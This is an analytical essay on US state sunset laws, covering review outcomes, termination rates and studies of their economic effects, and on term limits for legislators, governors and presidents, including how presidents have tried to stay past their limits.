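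### Ending an organization and ending its function

The Lottery Commission's case shows how little may stop when an organization ends, but a state can also end a form of regulation without abolishing the agency responsible for it. In the two legislative sessions before 2025, Texas eliminated 68 kinds of license, registration and permit, held by more than 100,000 businesses and people, including guard dog trainers and cemetery brokers. Those requirements ended whether or not the agency that had issued the licenses survived.

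Moving a function to another agency makes sense when the work is useful but the body doing it is too small or badly run. Baugus and Bose describe a 2002 review of the Maryland board that licensed electrologists, who remove hair with an electric current. The reviewers wanted licensing to continue, but there were too few license holders to pay for a separate board. The state closed the board and gave the work to a committee under its nursing board.

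Transfers can also overload the agency that receives the work. The Texas licensing department had taken on 25 programs in the decade before it got the lottery, and the lottery increased its staff by about half and multiplied its budget by six. In 2021, before the lottery transfer, the sunset commission found that decades of taking in new and troubled programs had stretched the department. A transfer can delay scrutiny as well. Texas law exempted programs that moved to the department after September 2016 from the department's 2021 review, so their next review is due in 2033.

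Legislators avoided that delay by giving the lottery its own expiry date. It will end on 1 September 2029 unless they renew it, and before then sunset staff must review whether it should continue and whether the department is the right agency to run it. In 2025, 58 House members voted for an amendment to end the lottery, too few to pass it, but in 2029 the lottery's opponents will only need to block a renewal bill at one veto point. Ardary (2026) reports in *Texas bills would end the lottery or ban drawing games* that senators have already filed two bills for the 2027 session, one to abolish the lottery and one to limit it to games without drawings.

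A drafter who wants an agency's work to end should therefore put an expiry date on the statute that authorizes the work, not only on the agency.

### What the totals count

The Texas Sunset Advisory Commission has carried out 603 reviews since 1977, according to its *Impact of Sunset Reviews*. The state abolished 42 agencies and programs (7%) outright and another 54 (9%) with their functions transferred or merged. McNeely's *Is the sun setting on the Texas sunset law?* gives a national rate of about 13% for 1976 to 1989, citing the National Conference of State Legislatures.

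| Who counted | Period | Reviews | Share terminated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stephens, 35 states | 1976–1981 | Nearly 1,500 | Almost 20% |
| National Conference of State Legislatures, all states with reviews | 1976–1989 | Not given | About 13% |
| Baugus and Bose, 11 states | 2005–2014 | 505 | 21%, or 11% without Ohio |
| Sunset Advisory Commission, Texas | Since 1977 | 603 | 7% outright, 9% with functions moved or merged |

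These rates depend heavily on what a state chooses to review, and perhaps on how it counts mergers. In 1980 Mississippi scheduled reviews of 16 agencies and found that only one was still functioning. Closing the other 15 would raise the termination rate without stopping any work. Ohio reviews many small boards and temporary committees, and it ended 79 of 274. McNeely wrote in the 1990s that Texas had terminated about 13% of the agencies it reviewed, close to the national rate. The state's rate of outright abolition is lower today, perhaps because the easy closures came early or because the commission now counts mergers separately. None of these figures shows how many of the agencies would have closed without a review. Estimating that requires statistical comparisons between states.

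The commission puts the savings from its work since 1985 at $1.1 billion, or $17 for every dollar the state has spent on the commission. The figures are its own and include its staff's forecasts of money not yet saved. In 2025, it forecast net savings of $135 million over five years. Its recommendations for the prison system would save $151 million, mostly by placing prisoners in rehabilitation programs sooner, while those for other agencies would add to costs. Most of the forecast therefore depends on the prison system meeting its targets.

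Baugus and Bose cite an earlier, higher estimate from a Nevada study, which credited the Texas reviews with $783.7 million in savings up to 2009 at a cost of $28.6 million, or about $27 per dollar spent. If the two estimates are comparable, the reviews since then have returned only about $9 per dollar. That would still be a good return, and it would fit the idea that early reviews found the largest savings. The lower return also makes South Carolina's experience look less like a contradiction, and the two states used different methods. South Carolina compared the cost of its reviews with the gains from closing programs, whereas Texas counts savings from every kind of recommendation, so Texas would look much worse by South Carolina's method.

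### Whether reforms count as success

Stephens argued that sunset reviews should not be judged by how many agencies they close. On this view, automatic termination is meant to improve agencies by making legislators examine ones they would otherwise ignore. Bruce Babbitt, then governor of Arizona, said in 1980 that for every agency a review closed, five others were radically changed. In Stephens's survey for Common Cause, a third of the states reported that agencies had fixed problems before their reviews began. But Common Cause had campaigned for the policy it was judging, and its evidence came mostly from the officials who ran the reviews. Almost half the states also said they lacked good measures of agency performance.

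The Texas commission reports that 80% of its recommendations to the legislature since 2001 have become law. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because 10 of the commission's 12 members are legislators and can avoid proposing what their colleagues would reject. The figure also counts a minor change to a board's procedures the same as a major reform.

Individual cases are more persuasive evidence that reviews lead to reform when a problem had gone uncorrected for a long time. Before a review in 2018 and 2019, Texas regulated alcohol under laws that had barely changed since 1935. Legislators then cut the number of license and permit types from 75 to 36, let small brewpubs sell beer to take away, and merged separate rules for beer and ale. Decades of inaction make it plausible that the review caused these changes, although the sunset law was already more than 40 years old.

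Reforms are a fair measure of a review's success if its purpose is to improve agencies, but a poor one if its purpose is to remove institutions that are no longer needed. A well-run agency can still be unnecessary, and a new 12-year term may make it harder to close. To keep the two purposes separate, reviewers can first decide whether the agency's function is needed, then ask how to improve the agency.

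Reforms also need a later check. Texas allows its state auditor to test whether agencies have carried out management changes, and legislators can order a limited review before the next full one is due. They ordered one for the Texas Funeral Service Commission, whose next full review is in 2031. Langford (2026) reported in November, in *Texas funeral agency hit for lax oversight of body donations*, that the reviewers had serious concerns about the agency's stability and operation. Without the limited review, those problems might have gone unexamined for several more years.

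### Lobbyists and the burden on staff

The people who pay most attention to a review are often those the agency regulates. In 70% of the states that Stephens surveyed, public hearings drew an average of 25 people or fewer, and a third of respondents said they heard only from licensed professionals. These professionals know the agency well, but they may want to keep a license requirement because it limits competition. Common Cause's Texas branch compared campaign contributions with the results of the state's 1979 reviews. Legislators adopted the smallest share of the commission's recommendations about the two groups that gave them the most money, the state bar and the real estate association. This does not prove that the money changed votes, since large, well-organized professions have other kinds of influence.

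Lobbyists have a second opportunity when the renewal bill reaches the legislature, because the bill attracts proposals that might fail on their own. During one review of the Texas utility regulator, legislators fought over whether to deregulate telephone companies. In 1993 lobbyists used the review of the state's insurance regulator to try to undo changes Governor Ann Richards was making. Richards called the process "the lobbyists' full-employment act" and joined the lieutenant governor and the speaker of the House in supporting a failed attempt to abolish it.

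Richards's appointees at the insurance regulator also complained that their staff spent much of their time answering the reviewers' questions. Common Cause found in a survey that a typical review took 500 hours of the reviewers' time and cost nearly $12,000, unadjusted for inflation, but the survey did not count the hours that agencies spent. States have reduced the burden by reviewing agencies less often or by adjusting the effort to suit the agency. Tennessee spent 6,000 hours reviewing its mental health department and fewer than 50 reviewing four agricultural boards combined. Quick reviews of small boards save money, but a small licensing board can keep many people out of an occupation, so its budget is a poor guide to how closely to review it.

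### Reviews as a bargaining tool

Baugus and Bose tried to explain why legislatures keep paying for reviews that close so few agencies. They first suspected that legislators used the threat of closure to extract donations and favors from the groups an agency regulates, in which case party leaders would want to control the review committees. In five of the 25 states with usable information, the majority party held a larger share of the committee than of the legislature. Legislative leaders took part in four of the 25, and only one state met both conditions. They concluded that this motive exists but is probably not the main one. Their test was indirect because they did not track donations around the time of a review.

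One argument for sunset reviews is that they help legislators bargain with the governor. The legislature creates an agency, but the governor's administration runs it, and over time the agency drifts toward what the governor wants. Most state legislators work part-time and know less than the officials they oversee. They can threaten to cut an agency's budget, but the agency often sits inside a large department, and few people believe legislators would cripple the whole department over one dispute. An expiry date lets legislators threaten that agency alone, so the governor and the agency's supporters have to offer them something in return for renewing it.

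The threat of expiry works only if legislatures sometimes carry it out. Baugus and Bose point out that Texas once let its dental licensing board expire after it failed to reach the compromise legislators wanted with another board. Texas has a dental board again, with its next review due in 2033, so the expiry was a penalty for failing to compromise, not a judgment that dentists needed no regulation. In the lottery dispute, the lieutenant governor, who presides over the Senate, led the campaign against the agency, while the governor largely stayed out of the argument.

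This theory explains why legislators value the reviews even when they renew nearly every agency, since agencies that fear closure will make concessions to avoid it. But the termination rate would probably also be low if agencies did not take the threat seriously. Researchers would have to compare agencies' behavior before and after their reviews to distinguish these explanations, which Baugus and Bose did not do. Even if they are right, an agency that becomes more responsive to legislators does not necessarily become more useful to the public. Where legislators depend on the groups that an agency regulates, giving the legislature more bargaining power may entrench the agency further.

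## Testing whether sunset laws change anything

To test what sunset laws change, researchers have compared states with and without them. Counting closed agencies is not enough, because some might have closed anyway and some of the survivors might have improved for fear of closure. The studies suggest that sunset laws may hold down spending and regulation, but the largest claimed benefit, a big rise in income, fails a simple check.

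### What a fair test needs

A fair test starts with an outcome that researchers can measure the same way everywhere. Gross domestic product (GDP), the value of everything an economy produces, qualifies, but oil prices and migration affect it far more than most state agencies do. The fee for a license, or the time it takes to get one, would be easier to connect to a sunset review, though comparable figures are harder to find.

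The test also requires similar states without the law, and few soon remained. Daniels's *Termination, Innovation and the American States* (1994) counts 36 states that adopted sunset laws between 1976 and 1981, which left only 14 without one. Those 14 included California, New York, Michigan and Ohio, which are poor matches for early adopters such as Alaska and New Mexico.

Politics is the hardest influence to rule out. Legislators who want smaller government may pass a sunset law, cut taxes and freeze hiring in the same year. If spending then falls, researchers may credit the sunset law with savings that came from the hiring freeze.

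The difference-in-differences method compares changes rather than levels. Suppose output per person rises from $30,000 to $36,000 in a state that passes a sunset law, and from $32,000 to $36,500 in states that do not. The first state gained $6,000 and the others $4,500, so the law's estimated effect is $1,500. Lasting differences between the states, such as geography, drop out of the calculation. But the estimate is right only if the first state would also have gained $4,500 without the law, an assumption economists call parallel trends. They can check whether output changed by similar amounts in these states before the law, but not what would have happened afterwards without it.

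States adopted sunset laws in different years. According to *Staggered Difference-in-Differences*, a textbook section on the method, standard regressions can give biased estimates when adoption dates differ, partly because they may compare late adopters with early adopters whose economies are still responding to their own laws. Newer versions of the method avoid such comparisons.

Synthetic control builds a stand-in for one state out of several others. A researcher studying Tennessee might find that a mix of 50% Kentucky, 30% Missouri and 20% Virginia had tracked Tennessee's output closely for years before a law passed. The gap between Tennessee and the mix afterwards is the estimated effect of the law. To judge whether the gap could be due to chance, the researcher repeats this for states that passed no such law and sees how often an equally large gap appears.

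### Innovation, spending and regulation

Daniels tested Garry Brewer and Peter deLeon's theory that a government's capacity to adopt new policies depends on its ability to end old ones. He ranked 48 states on three published indices of how quickly they had adopted new policies, the largest covering 88 policies. He then compared those ranks with when, if ever, each state passed a sunset law. On two of the indices, states that were usually slow to adopt new policies tended to pass sunset laws earlier. The correlations were modest, at −0.36 and −0.32, where −1 would be a perfect inverse match.

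Daniels also reported that adopters as a group were more innovative than non-adopters, which seems to contradict this. The contradiction probably comes from a labeling error. Ranks from 1 to 48 must average 24.5, and his group averages produce that figure only if the columns for adopters and non-adopters are swapped. After the swap, adopters are the less innovative group on all three indices, and the two findings agree.

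Two of the indices date from 1969 and 1973, before any state had a general sunset law, so they cannot show whether the laws made states more innovative. They are more useful as evidence of which kinds of states adopted the laws. Daniels suggested that weak legislatures struggled to oversee agencies and saw sunset reviews as a way to gain power over the bureaucracy and perhaps the governor. Adopters therefore differed from other states before their laws took effect, and simply comparing the two would mix the laws' effects with those earlier differences.

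Waller's (2009) doctoral dissertation in economics, *The Expenditure Effects of Sunset Laws in State Governments*, examined state spending, which reviews could plausibly change. Using data on spending and employment, Waller found that states with sunset programs spent less while providing more services. The improvement seemed to come from legislators overseeing agencies more closely, not from closing obsolete ones. It was most strongly associated with comprehensive programs, which carry out the most reviews. This fits the idea that an expiry date gives legislators bargaining power over agencies. But a state that chooses to review everything may also be keener to save money in other ways.

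*State Regulatory Review* (Sobel and Dove, 2012) compared the amount of regulation in all 50 states. Its six measures included a *Forbes* magazine ranking, spending on enforcement, the number of regulations challenged in each state's supreme court and, for 28 states, the number of rules issued in 2007. Sobel and Dove estimated how each measure varied with a state's procedures for reviewing regulations, such as cost-benefit analysis, review by the attorney general, and sunset provisions for rules or agencies.

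Sobel and Dove found that sunset provisions were the most effective procedure. States with these provisions regulated less on all six measures when the measures were expressed per resident wherever possible. When Sobel and Dove instead used totals and controlled for population separately, the link was statistically significant on three of the six. A requirement to estimate each rule's effect on the state budget also looked effective in the per-resident analysis, but it had no significant effect on any measure in the analysis of totals.

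The version with totals used 20 variables to explain differences in the number of rules among only 28 states, so a few unusual states could easily determine the result. It implied that having a sunset provision goes with 248 fewer rules a year that directly affect the economy, although Illinois issued only 183 such rules in total. Stuart Shapiro and Deborah Borie-Holtz, who had compiled these counts for an earlier study, found little evidence that review procedures affected how much states regulate.

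Sobel and Dove also had data from only one point in time for each measure, so they could not see whether regulation fell after a state adopted its law. They dismissed the possibility that heavy regulation leads states to adopt strict reviews, because states with strict reviews would then have more regulation, not less. But they did not address the possibility that politicians who dislike regulation both pass sunset laws and issue few rules. Some of their analyses controlled for each state's Democratic vote in 2008, which is only a rough measure of such attitudes. A low number of rules is not a benefit in itself, since some of the missing rules may have been useful.

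### An estimate of economic growth

In *An Iridescent Sunset*, published in the *Journal of Regulatory Economics* in October 2025, Ryan Quandt and Tanner Jones asked whether sunset laws make states richer. They later released the data under the same title (Quandt and Jones, 2026). They followed the states from 1963 to 2021 and distinguished between laws that set expiry dates for agencies, laws that set them for rules, and reviews led by the executive branch. They say earlier research found no difference in spending between states with more sunset provisions and states with fewer, which conflicts with Waller's result.

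Using difference-in-differences, Quandt and Jones estimated that sunset provisions raised GDP per person by 59.8%, or $14,000 in 2022 dollars. In a March 2026 policy brief for the Archbridge Institute, Quandt gave a lower figure of about 27%, or roughly $9,000, within ten years of adoption, with the gains tapering off after about five years. Dropping states that had no good match reduced the average further, and some groups of adopters showed small or negative effects. Quandt concluded that a subset of states accounts for the largest estimates.

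Even the lower figure implies a very large increase in growth. For output per person to be 27% higher after ten years, it would have to grow about 2.4% a year faster (1.27^(1/10) − 1). US output per person has grown by roughly 2% a year over the long run, so a sunset law would have to more than double a state's growth rate for a decade. If nearly all the gain came in the first five years, the extra growth would be 4.9% a year during those years.

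Closing minor boards could not produce growth like that. Daniels cites a count of 271 state bodies closed in the first six years of sunset laws, an average of fewer than eight per adopting state. Florida closed 90 agencies from 1978 onward but created 104 new ones. The $1.1 billion that Texas credits to its reviews comes to about $35 per current resident over four decades. Budget savings are not the same as economic growth, but $35 is far less than $9,000. The Cicero Institute's *Sunset and Cost Benefit Analysis Reforms in the State Regulatory Process* (2024), which urges states to adopt sunset provisions, cites an estimate that the build-up of federal rules since 1980 has slowed growth by 0.8 percentage points a year. The 27% figure would require a state sunset law to have three times that effect.

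Oil is one likely reason for such a high estimate. Alaska, Louisiana, New Mexico, Oklahoma and Texas all adopted sunset laws in 1976 or 1977, and high oil prices enriched them over the next few years. The Trans-Alaska pipeline also opened in 1977, the year of Alaska's law. Michigan and Ohio, which had no sunset laws, were losing factory jobs. Poorer southern states, many of them early adopters, had also been catching up with the rest of the country for decades. A difference-in-differences estimate would include all of this in the effect of sunset laws unless the researchers' adjustments removed it. Gains that taper off after five years would also fade at about the time oil prices began to fall. Anyone with the published data could test this explanation by repeating the analysis without the energy-producing states.

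To explain the timing, Quandt and Jones argue that the first reviews cleared a backlog of low-value agencies and rules, which freed money and staff for better uses once but did not permanently raise growth. Later reviews found less to remove, and agencies learned how to survive them. Closures did slow down. Daniels cites a later survey that put the total at only 325 by January 1989, so states closed about 54 bodies in the second period, compared with 271 in the first. A backlog can explain why gains would come early, but not why they would be so large.

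Having fewer laws also may not make a state richer. *The Effect of New Legislation on State Economies* (2026), a Princeton senior thesis covering 1966 to 2012, confirmed an earlier finding that growth in a state's legal code raises its economic growth per person. The finding concerns statutes rather than agency rules, and it may also reflect reverse causation, since growing economies may need more laws. Still, it gives some reason not to assume that removing rules would bring a huge gain.

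Quandt is chief economist at the Cicero Institute, which campaigns for sunset laws and argues in *Regulatory Sunset* for an expiry date on every regulation. This affiliation does not make the estimate wrong, and Quandt has published results that weaken it. But researchers whose employer has no stake in the answer should replicate the finding.

### Tennessee's expiring rules

Using synthetic control, Quandt and Jones found only one robust result, a gain of about $3,000 per person in Tennessee. According to the Cicero Institute's *New Research*, the estimates for New Hampshire and Utah, which also put expiry dates on rules, were positive but inconclusive, and Idaho's reform was too recent to evaluate fully. When researchers test several states, one may show a large effect by chance.

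Tennessee's law is strict as written. A permanent rule expires on 30 June of the year after an agency files it, unless legislators pass a law to continue it. Without renewal, a rule therefore lasts about six to 18 months, depending on when it was filed. The law, as published by the legal research service Counsel Stack, also requires the agency to justify the rule at a public hearing with "convincing evidence". Legislators consider, among other factors, whether the agency had the authority to make the rule, whether the people it affects can easily understand it, and whether it harms businesses unnecessarily. They alone decide whether the agency has met the standard, and nobody can challenge their decision in court.

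In practice, legislators renew the rules in bulk. The Tennessee General Assembly's *Public Chapter 433* (1997) renewed the rules filed the year before, apart from any listed exceptions, and *Public Chapter No. 929* did the same in 2016. The most recent act, summarized in Plural Policy's *HB 285* (2025), keeps the rules that were due to expire in June 2025 in force until an agency or the legislature changes them. Sobel and Dove cite research showing that legislators declined to extend only one rule from 2005 through 2010.

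A rule that is renewed once can therefore last indefinitely. *The Jungle of Red Tape* (2022), by the Beacon Center, a Tennessee think tank, blames this lack of later review for the growth of the state's regulations to more than 100,000. Legislators had already ordered the state's first comprehensive review of all rules, with the first reports due by December 2023.

The threat of expiry may still influence agencies before the vote. An agency that expects a hostile hearing can withdraw or soften a rule, and that rule would not appear in a count of expired rules. Legislators can also ask for changes as a condition of renewal. But nobody has shown that such changes were large enough to add $3,000 per person, or about $15 billion a year for Tennessee's roughly five million residents in the early 1990s.

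The estimate also has a problem with dates. The Cicero Institute dates Tennessee's adoption to 1991, but the statute's history begins in 1982, and Sobel and Dove say the state began putting expiry dates on new rules that year. Legislators amended the statute in 1991, as they did in most years. If rules had been expiring since 1982, the "before" period in the comparison included nine years under the law. The estimate would then reflect the 1991 amendment or something else that changed at about that time. For example, General Motors opened its Saturn car factory in the state in 1990. One factory would not explain a $15 billion gain, but the wider growth of car manufacturing might explain part of it.

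### Making renewal a real decision

The studies suggest that sunset laws may reduce spending and regulation somewhat when legislators use them to oversee agencies. They do not provide a credible estimate of the laws' effect on economic growth.

Quandt recommends requiring active renewal votes, avoiding automatic extensions and staggering the reviews so that each gets proper attention. The advice is sensible, but the evidence for it is indirect, because none of these studies compared separate votes with bulk renewals. Waller's result favors frequent and thorough reviews. Tennessee's experience shows that a required vote does not make expiry credible if one act can renew a whole year's rules. The Competitive Enterprise Institute supports expiry dates, but its *The Beauty of Regulatory Sunsets* complains that many states' reviews have become "essentially checkboxes", with rules reauthorized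 unchanged.

Voting separately on every rule and agency would overwhelm a part-time legislature. A workable compromise is to renew the uncontroversial ones together but require a recorded vote on each one that reviewers have criticized. Legislators would then have to defend keeping a criticized rule or agency, and those who wanted to end it would not have to reject the whole package.

A legislature introducing expiry dates could also run a better test than any of these studies. It could choose by lot which agencies' rules expire first, have the rest expire several years later, and compare license fees, waiting times and spending in the two groups. Both groups would have the same legislators, governor and economy, so this would separate the law's effects from those of the politics behind it far better than comparing Alaska with Ohio. Some agencies in the second group might start improving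 early, which would make the effect look smaller, and a test with a few dozen agencies could detect only large effects.

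## Limiting how long people hold office

A term limit sets an end date for a person's time in office, as a sunset clause does for a law. The officeholder must then leave even if most voters would choose them again. Ginsburg and colleagues describe presidential term limits as default rules, since a president with enough support can amend the constitution and stay. Amendments usually need a supermajority, so these limits are harder to overturn than the expiry date of an ordinary law. Researchers have asked whether term limits benefit voters in US states, where officeholders generally obey them, but in many other countries the more pressing question is whether presidents will leave office.

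### Drafting the limit

Drafters first decide how many terms to allow. Paraguay's 1992 constitution allows a president one five-year term because of the country's long history of authoritarian rule, according to *The Law and Politics of Presidential Term Limit Evasion* (Versteeg, Horley and colleagues, 2020). South Korea also allows only one, and many people there think five years is too short to govern effectively. Allowing a second term lets voters keep a good president for longer and gives first-term presidents a reason to please them. But it also lets presidents use the powers of the office to campaign for reelection.

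A term limit can bar someone from office for life or only require them to take a break. Americans can elect the same president only twice. Russia's constitution barred more than two terms in a row, so in 2008 Vladimir Putin became prime minister, backed a loyal successor who had never run for office, and returned as president in 2012. El Salvador used to require ten years out of office. A gap that long gives rivals time to establish themselves, whereas a president who has to sit out only one term may need only a loyal successor in order to return.

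The wording of a term limit has to anticipate people who will look for ways around it. The US limit restricts how often a person may be elected president, and the legal scholar Akhil Amar has argued that someone could hold the office for up to 16 years by alternating it with the vice presidency. Guatemala's constitution bars a president's close relatives from running for the job. In 2011 the president's wife, Sandra Torres, divorced him so that she could run, but the supreme court barred her because the divorce was plainly meant to avoid the rule.

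The last choice is which offices to cover. In the United States, term limits apply to the president, the governors of 36 states and the legislators of 15, according to the research review *Term Limits* (Fowler, 2024). They do not apply to members of Congress, although polls suggest that most Americans want them to. The reasons for a limit differ between offices. A legislator who stays for 30 years may become complacent or too friendly with lobbyists, but has only one vote. A president who stays may gain control of the courts, the army and the officials who count votes, and voters may then be unable to remove the president.

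### Arguments for and against rotation

Voters sometimes keep a legislator they dislike because seniority brings money to their district. Suppose ten districts share $1 billion of state spending, and senior legislators can steer more of it home. If all ten have senior legislators, each district gets $100 million. If one elects a newcomer, it gets only $60 million and the others divide the rest. If all ten elect newcomers, each gets $100 million again. Voters in every district might prefer a new legislator, but none want to be the first to elect one. Fowler calls this a collective action problem, and a term limit is one solution because it eventually makes every district give up its senior legislator.

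Legislatures could also reduce the reward for seniority, which is the source of the problem. They could limit how long anyone chairs a committee, or choose chairs for their accomplishments rather than their years of service. Either reform would leave voters free to keep a legislator they like.

The wish to be re-elected can also distort policy. Politicians may prefer conspicuous airport security checks to intelligence work that would prevent more attacks, because voters see the checks. They may keep too many people in prison because the public hears about a released prisoner who commits a crime, but not about a prisoner who should have been released years earlier. An official who cannot run again is free of these pressures, but is also free to do less work or to adopt policies that voters would reject for good reasons.

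The founders of the United States disagreed about term limits for presidents. Thomas Jefferson wanted limits to curb presidents' ambition, while Alexander Hamilton feared that former presidents would cause trouble.

Term limits have two main drawbacks. They remove the candidate voters chose last time, who is probably better than average, and they weaken the incentive to do well in the final term. Fowler compares this to telling a successful chief executive that the company will fire them at the end of the year whatever its results. Lost experience may be a third drawback, but nobody knows how large it is. Legislators all gain experience at the same rate, so researchers struggle to separate its effects from those of other changes over the same years.

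Incumbents may win because voters approve of them, so high re-election rates aren't necessarily a sign of entrenchment. In an earlier study, Fowler estimated that party accounted for 64% of US incumbents' electoral success, since a district that leans toward one party tends to keep electing that party's candidates. The estimates were 12% for other qualities of the candidates and 24% for the benefits of holding office.

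Fowler concludes that most of this success reflects voters' choices. But the figures are a weaker argument against term limits than they seem, because a limit leaves most of the party advantage in place. When a Republican legislator reaches the limit in a Republican district, voters will probably elect another Republican. They lose the 12% that belongs to the individual. The limit also removes the 24%, which is the part closest to entrenchment, but only until the successor builds up the same advantages.

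### How governors and legislators behave in their last term

Timothy Besley and Anne Case found in 1995 that US governors who could not run again taxed and spent more than those who could. Whether that is good or bad depends partly on one's politics. The comparison also mixes two effects that may work in opposite directions. Governors at their limit have less reason to please voters, but most have won more than one election, which suggests they are more capable than average.

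James Alt, Ethan Bueno de Mesquita and Shanna Rose separated the two effects in a 2011 study. Several states had replaced a one-term limit for governors with a two-term limit, which gave the researchers three groups to compare:

| Governor | Elections won | Can run again |
|---|---|---|
| Only term under a one-term limit | One | No |
| First term under a two-term limit | One | Yes |
| Second term under a two-term limit | Two | No |

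Comparing governors who had won once and could run again with those who had won once and had to leave shows the effect of incentives. Comparing governors who had to leave after one win with those who had to leave after two shows the effect of selection by voters. States had faster economic growth and lower borrowing costs under governors who could run again, and also under those who had won twice, than under governors who had to leave after one win. The better results under two-time winners may partly reflect experience, since they had already had a full term to learn the job.

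On this evidence, a one-term limit is the worst choice for governors. Under a two-term limit, first-term governors have a reason to do well because they can run again, and second-term governors have at least won re-election. A one-term limit loses both benefits. The study cannot rule out every other explanation, since states chose when to change their rules and may have changed other policies at about the same time.

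Alexander Fouirnaies and Andrew Hall (2022) found a similar loss of effort among state legislators. Legislators sponsored fewer bills, got less done on committees and missed more votes in terms when they could not run again than in terms when they could. The study compared each legislator with their own record, so the result cannot be due to term limits attracting lazier candidates. Sponsoring fewer bills may do no harm, since legislators introduce many only for show, but missing votes is harder to excuse.

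Other researchers have estimated the overall effect of introducing term limits for state legislators. One study found that limits move the parties' legislators further apart ideologically, which leaves moderate voters less well represented. Fowler found evidence that limits also slow economic growth, but calls it only suggestive. States tended to adopt limits when their economies were already declining, so their economies might have stayed weak without the limits.

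### Power moving to governors and staff

When a legislature loses its experienced members, people who know more than the newcomers may gain influence. Carey, Niemi, Powell and Moncrief tested this by surveying state legislators in all 50 states, about 40% of whom replied. Wikisum's *Carey, Moncrief, Niemi, and Powell*, a set of graduate students' notes on the 2003 version of the study, reports that legislators in states with term limits described their governors as more powerful, and their party leaders and committee chairs as less powerful, than legislators elsewhere did. The two groups differed little in how they described the influence of staff, agency officials and interest groups.

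Fowler's review draws on further research and concludes that legislators lose influence to staff and agency officials as well as to governors. The shift toward governors is better supported than the shift toward staff. Term limits could either increase or reduce the influence of staff. New legislators depend on people who understand the budget, but staff and lobbyists often owe their influence to years of working with the same committee chairs, and they have to start again when those chairs leave.

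The survey recorded only what legislators believed about power, and most of those invited did not answer. States that adopted limits also differed from the rest, and their governors may have been stronger even before the limits. Comparing the same states before and after they adopted limits would be more convincing.

Term limits did not change who served as much as their supporters had hoped. Legislators in states with limits had about the same incomes, ages, religions and racial backgrounds as those elsewhere, with perhaps slightly more women. But they reported spending less time on fundraising and campaigning, and giving more weight to the whole state's interests than to their own district's. This fits the argument about seniority, because money for the district matters less to someone who will soon have to leave. Their answers would also make sense if they were planning to run for statewide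 office, or if the campaigns for term limits had taught them what voters wanted to hear.

Drafters can reduce the loss of knowledge by staggering term limits so that only some experienced legislators leave each year. Legislatures can also rotate senior staff, but they would lose even more expertise.

### How often presidents leave on time

Versteeg and colleagues studied what presidents do when their time runs out. They followed 234 incumbents in 106 countries whose final terms were due to end between 2000 and August 2018, counting some presidents more than once. About a third of those who reached their limit tried to stay. Outside the strongest democracies, about half did. (The 60 attempts are only about a quarter of 234, presumably because some of the presidents left before reaching their limits.)

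Forty of the 60 attempts to stay past a term limit succeeded. If a third of presidents who reach their limit try to stay and two-thirds of those succeed, about 22% get past it (1/3 × 2/3). If the success rate is the same outside the strongest democracies, about 33% of presidents who reach their limit there get past it.

The researchers counted an attempt as serious if it involved any formal step, such as proposing an amendment or bringing a court case. They also counted less formal efforts if the president took concrete steps and caused public unrest, but they left out jokes and passing remarks. In six of the 60 cases, a former or future president stood to benefit rather than the incumbent.

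Most presidents left office when their term limit required it, but the limit may not be the reason. George Washington stepped down after two terms although no rule required it, and his successors followed the custom until Franklin Roosevelt broke it. Versteeg and colleagues know of no study that has isolated the effect of the limit. Ginsburg and colleagues used constitutions from a much longer period and found that leaders in established democracies obeyed their limits remarkably often. They also found no evidence that term limits make democracies more likely to collapse.

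No leader simply ignored the constitution in any of the 60 attempts, although leaders did so at least nine times between 1870 and 1993. Elected presidents now want their rule to look lawful, and violating a term limit is unusually hard to hide because anyone can count the years. China's government routinely violates the free speech clause of its constitution without amending it, but the legislature voted 2,958 to two to remove the presidential term limit before Xi Jinping could serve a third term.

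### The legal routes around a limit

Versteeg and colleagues sorted the attempts by the main method each president used.

| Route | Attempts | Successes | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amending the constitution | 40 | 25 | 63% |
| Adopting a new constitution and restarting the count | 5 | 5 | 100% |
| Having a court reinterpret the limit | 6 | 5 | 83% |
| Installing a successor the president can control | 6 | 2 | 33% |
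| Delaying the election | 3 | 3 | 100% |
| All routes | 60 | 40 | 67% |

The perfect records rest on a handful of cases. Presidents also presumably attempt what they think will work, so the records do not show that a president could choose any of these routes and expect to win. All nine attempts that combined two or more routes succeeded.

**Amending the constitution** gives a president the firmest legal basis for staying past a term limit, because the constitution then permits the extra time. In Rwanda, 3.6 million people signed petitions asking parliament to let Paul Kagame run again, and official results showed 98% support in a referendum. The new rules could keep Kagame in office until 2034, giving him about 35 years in power, but they limit later presidents to ten years.

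All 16 amendments classed as abolishing the term limit passed, while 11 of the 15 that would have added a term failed. Abolition did better because strong presidents ask for it and weaker ones ask for less, not because it is easier to achieve. The classification also slightly overstates abolition's success, because it excludes a failed attempt in Malawi. President Bakili Muluzi tried to abolish the limit in 2002 and lost by three votes, then asked for a single extra term and failed again.

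**A new constitution** lets a president argue that earlier terms no longer count. Bolivia adopted one in 2009, three years after Evo Morales took office, and its constitutional court later ruled that his first term did not count toward the new two-term limit. Few presidents write a constitution just for this purpose, because an assembly with the power to change everything is hard to control. For example, Robert Mugabe called for a new constitution in Zimbabwe, and the one adopted introduced term limits. Abdoulaye Wade of Senegal is also counted as a success because he won the legal argument in 2012, but he then lost the election, partly because voters resented the attempt.

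**Court reinterpretation** requires a president to persuade only a few judges. Nicaragua's supreme court ruled in 2009 that the presidential term limit violated the right to equality, because it applied to presidents but not legislators, and would cause Daniel Ortega's "political death". In Burundi, Pierre Nkurunziza argued that his first term did not count because the legislature, not the public, had chosen him for it. The constitutional court agreed in 2015, after the court's vice president had fled the country, citing death threats.

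**Installing a controlled successor** is the least reliable way around a term limit. The outgoing president needs the successor to obey, but the successor now holds the presidency and has little reason to. Putin managed it with Dmitry Medvedev. In Kenya in 2002, Daniel arap Moi picked the inexperienced Uhuru Kenyatta over senior figures in the ruling party, who joined the opposition and helped defeat Kenyatta. Choosing a relative may secure loyalty but offends others. Mugabe's party turned against him when he tried to make his wife his successor.

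**Delaying the election** requires a crisis serious enough to be a believable excuse, and people usually stop accepting the excuse within a couple of years. Angola was an exception. Its civil war ended in 2002, the year José Eduardo dos Santos was due to leave office, but repeated delays kept him in power for ten more years before he faced an election.

### Why courts rarely stop presidents

Courts played some part in 30% of presidents' successful attempts to stay past their term limits. Over the same period, only one national court, Colombia's constitutional court, stopped such an attempt. It had allowed an amendment that gave Álvaro Uribe a second term, but in 2010 it blocked a referendum on a third. The judges found that the change would in effect replace the constitution, which only a specially elected assembly could do. Uribe left office even though he was very popular at the time.

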